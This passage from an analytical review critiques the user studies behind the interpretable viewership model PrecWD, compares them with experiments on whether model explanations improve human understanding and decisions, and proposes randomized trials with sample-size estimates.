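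The students then saw all five models in random order and could switch. In the end, 105 of the 140 chose PrecWD. That included 75% of those who had started with it (21 of 28) and 75% of those who had started with another model (84 of 112), so the preference doesn't seem to come from familiarity. The 84 who switched to PrecWD gave it a mean trust rating of 2.217, compared with 1.054 for their original model.

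SHAP doesn't report the effect of a one-unit increase, so in a second study Xie and Liu showed participants only the order of the features and the direction of their effects. They recruited 65 students and kept 55. Mean trust was 2.080 for PrecWD and 1.470 for SHAP, and mean usefulness was 2.007 and 1.300, respectively. Both differences are significant at the 1% level.

### What the ratings measure

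In the first study, Xie and Liu told the students that more reasonable variables and weights would make the predictions more accurate, and that their compensation depended on accuracy. Without viewership data, the students could judge a weight only by whether it matched their expectations, so their ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

Xie and Liu's own account supports this reading. They write that PrecWD gained trust because its top features (readability, medical knowledge and sentiment) agree with earlier research and common perception. Wide & Deep gave the most weight to whether the description contains numbers, and SHAP suggested that extra audio tracks reduce views. People might have trusted an invented list of sensible features as much as PrecWD's.

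At least one group of students was also given wrong information about accuracy. The SHAP group saw an explanation of PrecWD's predictor, so the predictions behind it were identical to PrecWD's, however odd the weights looked. The variational autoencoder group was probably misinformed too, if its model was PrecWD with a different generator, because PrecWD doesn't use the generator to predict.

The lesson also required students shown SHAP values or linear-part weights to read them as unit effects before continuing, although neither are unit effects. The second study avoids this problem by leaving out the weights, but it uses the same rating questions.

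Each group also saw only one list of seven features, about one video. The first study therefore shows how students rated five particular lists, which is weak evidence about the five methods that produced them. PrecWD could produce a less plausible list if it were trained on other data, and it should if those data contain surprising patterns.

Neither study tested whether the explanations helped anyone predict viewership, choose a better change to a video or attract more viewers. The questions with correct answers only checked that students could read the chart, and everyone had to pass them.

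Xie and Liu point out in their defence that there is no standard quantitative test and that most computer science papers present explanations without any evaluation. They say business researchers have agreed that the most appropriate test is a user study in which participants rate a model in a survey. They chose to measure trust and usefulness to match their definitions of interpretability. They report that answers within each questionnaire were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.963 for trust and 0.975 for usefulness (the maximum is 1).

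These are fair reasons to collect ratings, and few papers on the other designs test their explanations on people. But consistent answers don't show that the students understood the model or could use it. One of the four works that Xie and Liu cite as precedent relied mainly on measurements of behaviour, and its results give reason not to rely on ratings.

### Exact effects and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York City apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. In the main design, the model used either two or eight features, and participants saw its predictions either with or without its coefficients. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

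The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. In a linear model, each coefficient is the exact total effect of its feature with the other features held fixed, so the experiments tested this kind of explanation under nearly ideal conditions.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. The reported test statistic implies an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups that had a model. But these participants followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although most would have done better to follow the predictions.

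They did report more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this didn't change how closely they followed it. Researchers relying on ratings would have counted the increase in confidence as a success. The increase did not reappear in the second experiment, which had 750 participants.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then tested whether people could catch a model's mistake. They showed participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added the full amount for every bathroom. Participants who could see the model's coefficients corrected this error less than those who couldn't. We estimate the difference at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second and fourth.

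In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own price for every apartment before they saw the model, and the coefficients made no detectable difference. In the fourth, a warning about the unusual combination of rooms largely removed the gap. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's output, following it and estimating prices.

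The experiments involved laypeople and one simple model, and didn't ask participants to decide what to change about an apartment. The results still suggest that creators who study PrecWD's list of exact effects may overlook that their own video is unlike anything in the training data.

### Do specialists read the charts correctly?

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists, who should find such explanations easier to use. The researchers planted six common problems in census data on income and watched 11 data scientists examine a model of the data. Six participants used the curves of an additive model, and five used SHAP charts for boosted trees.

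Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average. For one problem, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four participants noticed. One saw the spike in the additive model's curve and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". The pneumonia researchers had caught their model's error about asthma by inspecting this kind of term, but people evidently don't always question a curve they can read.

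Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and tools. Those using the additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately, and with less mental effort, than those using SHAP. This favours additive models, although the two tools explained different models. Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the scores meant in explanations of single predictions, and only 1.9% did so for plots of single features.

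The researchers showed about half of the participants manipulated charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants rated the model's readiness highly. Participants with more machine learning experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, tended to give lower ratings.

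Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, interviewed and observed 23 data scientists and also found that experience affected how they used interpretability tools. Novices were driven by curiosity, while experts valued efficiency and were more cautious.

In a test closer to the purpose of total effects, people work out how a prediction will change. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* includes such questions in a study of 25 people that compares the paper's model with a GA2M. But the questions about the paper's model always came first, after a warm-up, and the GA2M appeared with only one data set, so the study can't establish which model is easier to use.

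### Does a more faithful explanation help more?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this by varying how correct an explanation was. They showed 200 people irregular curves and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The answer depended on whether a peak or a valley had been added to one short stretch of the curve, and the added shape was hard to find by eye. A heatmap highlighted either the right stretch or one that only partly overlapped with it. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then took a test on 20 more without it. Guessing would get about 50% of the answers right.

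| Overlap with the right stretch | Mean test accuracy | Difference from full overlap, in standard deviations | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −0.31 (inconclusive) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −0.76 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −0.87 | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness clearly mattered, but even with a fully correct heatmap, only 23 of 51 participants scored 80% or more, and only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without one.

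The participants' own ratings were a poor measure of their understanding. In the group with the least correct heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did little better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43) and mostly close to zero otherwise. Baer and colleagues tested highlighted curves, and their result may not carry over to lists of weights. If it does, ratings such as those in the PrecWD studies are least informative when the explanation is wrong.

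People can also prefer one explanation method but perform better with another. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) tested explanations of image classifiers on 43 people in 976 trials. Participants preferred the paper's new method in 60.1% of trials and an older one, Grad-CAM, in 15.2%. The new method was faster to use, but participants guessed correctly slightly less often with it (89.7%) than with Grad-CAM (91.7%).

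The study closest to everyday work comes from fraud detection. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets, one of which contained real financial transactions. Reviewers saw a model's risk score, either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, and decided whether the case was risky.

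None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, the best version multiplied the odds of a correct decision by an estimated 1.19, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit and a small harm are both possible. Three versions had a clearer effect on confidence, raising the odds of a higher rating by 49% to 58%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations may encourage people to rely on a model too much.

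They also checked whether standard computer tests, including those that remove the top-ranked features, predict how people respond to explanations. Better scores on these tests weren't associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence. The tests can still show whether an explanation describes the model, but they don't replace tests with users.

### Evidence from practice

These experiments measured ratings, guesses and decisions. None of them tested what happened when people changed a feature because of its reported effect. Xie and Liu don't report a trial with creators either. They project that PrecWD could bring benefits of up to $6.57 billion a year, but they base this on its more accurate predictions, not on its explanations.

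Readable models have helped the people who build them. In the pneumonia study and Rudin's electrical grid project, experts used them to find faults in the models or their data. A creator instead needs evidence that changing a feature based on the model's explanation brings in more viewers.

A randomized trial could test a reported effect directly. The readability of a video's description has the largest total effect of the features Xie and Liu list, and a channel's owner can rewrite a description without filming anything. A health organization could make the descriptions of a random half of its published videos easier to read and leave the rest unchanged. The difference between the two groups' changes in daily views would estimate a causal effect on viewers, which the organization could compare with the gain PrecWD predicted.

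That trial wouldn't show whether creators benefit from seeing the explanations. To find out, researchers could randomly divide creators into four groups and give them equal time to revise their next videos. One group would see PrecWD's total effects for its drafts, another would see SHAP values for the same predictor, a third would get a general checklist of good practice, and the last would get no advice. The checklist group is important because advice to write clearly may work just as well when it doesn't come from a model.

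The main outcome would be actual views after a fixed period, such as three months. The analysis should count all creators in their assigned groups, even if they ignored the advice. Researchers should also record what each creator changed and how the creator expected the model's prediction to change. If views didn't rise, these records would help researchers tell whether creators had misread the explanations, ignored them, or followed them without success.

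Such a trial would have to be large because viewership varies so much. PrecWD's squared error for the logarithm of total views, 2.411, is a rough estimate of the variation that known features leave unexplained. Assuming natural logarithms and independent videos, a two-group trial would need about 80 videos per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of views at the 5% significance level. It would need about 1,140 per group for a 20% increase and 4,170 for a 10% increase. Including several videos by the same creator would raise these numbers, since those videos aren't independent, but adjusting for each creator's earlier viewership could lower them.
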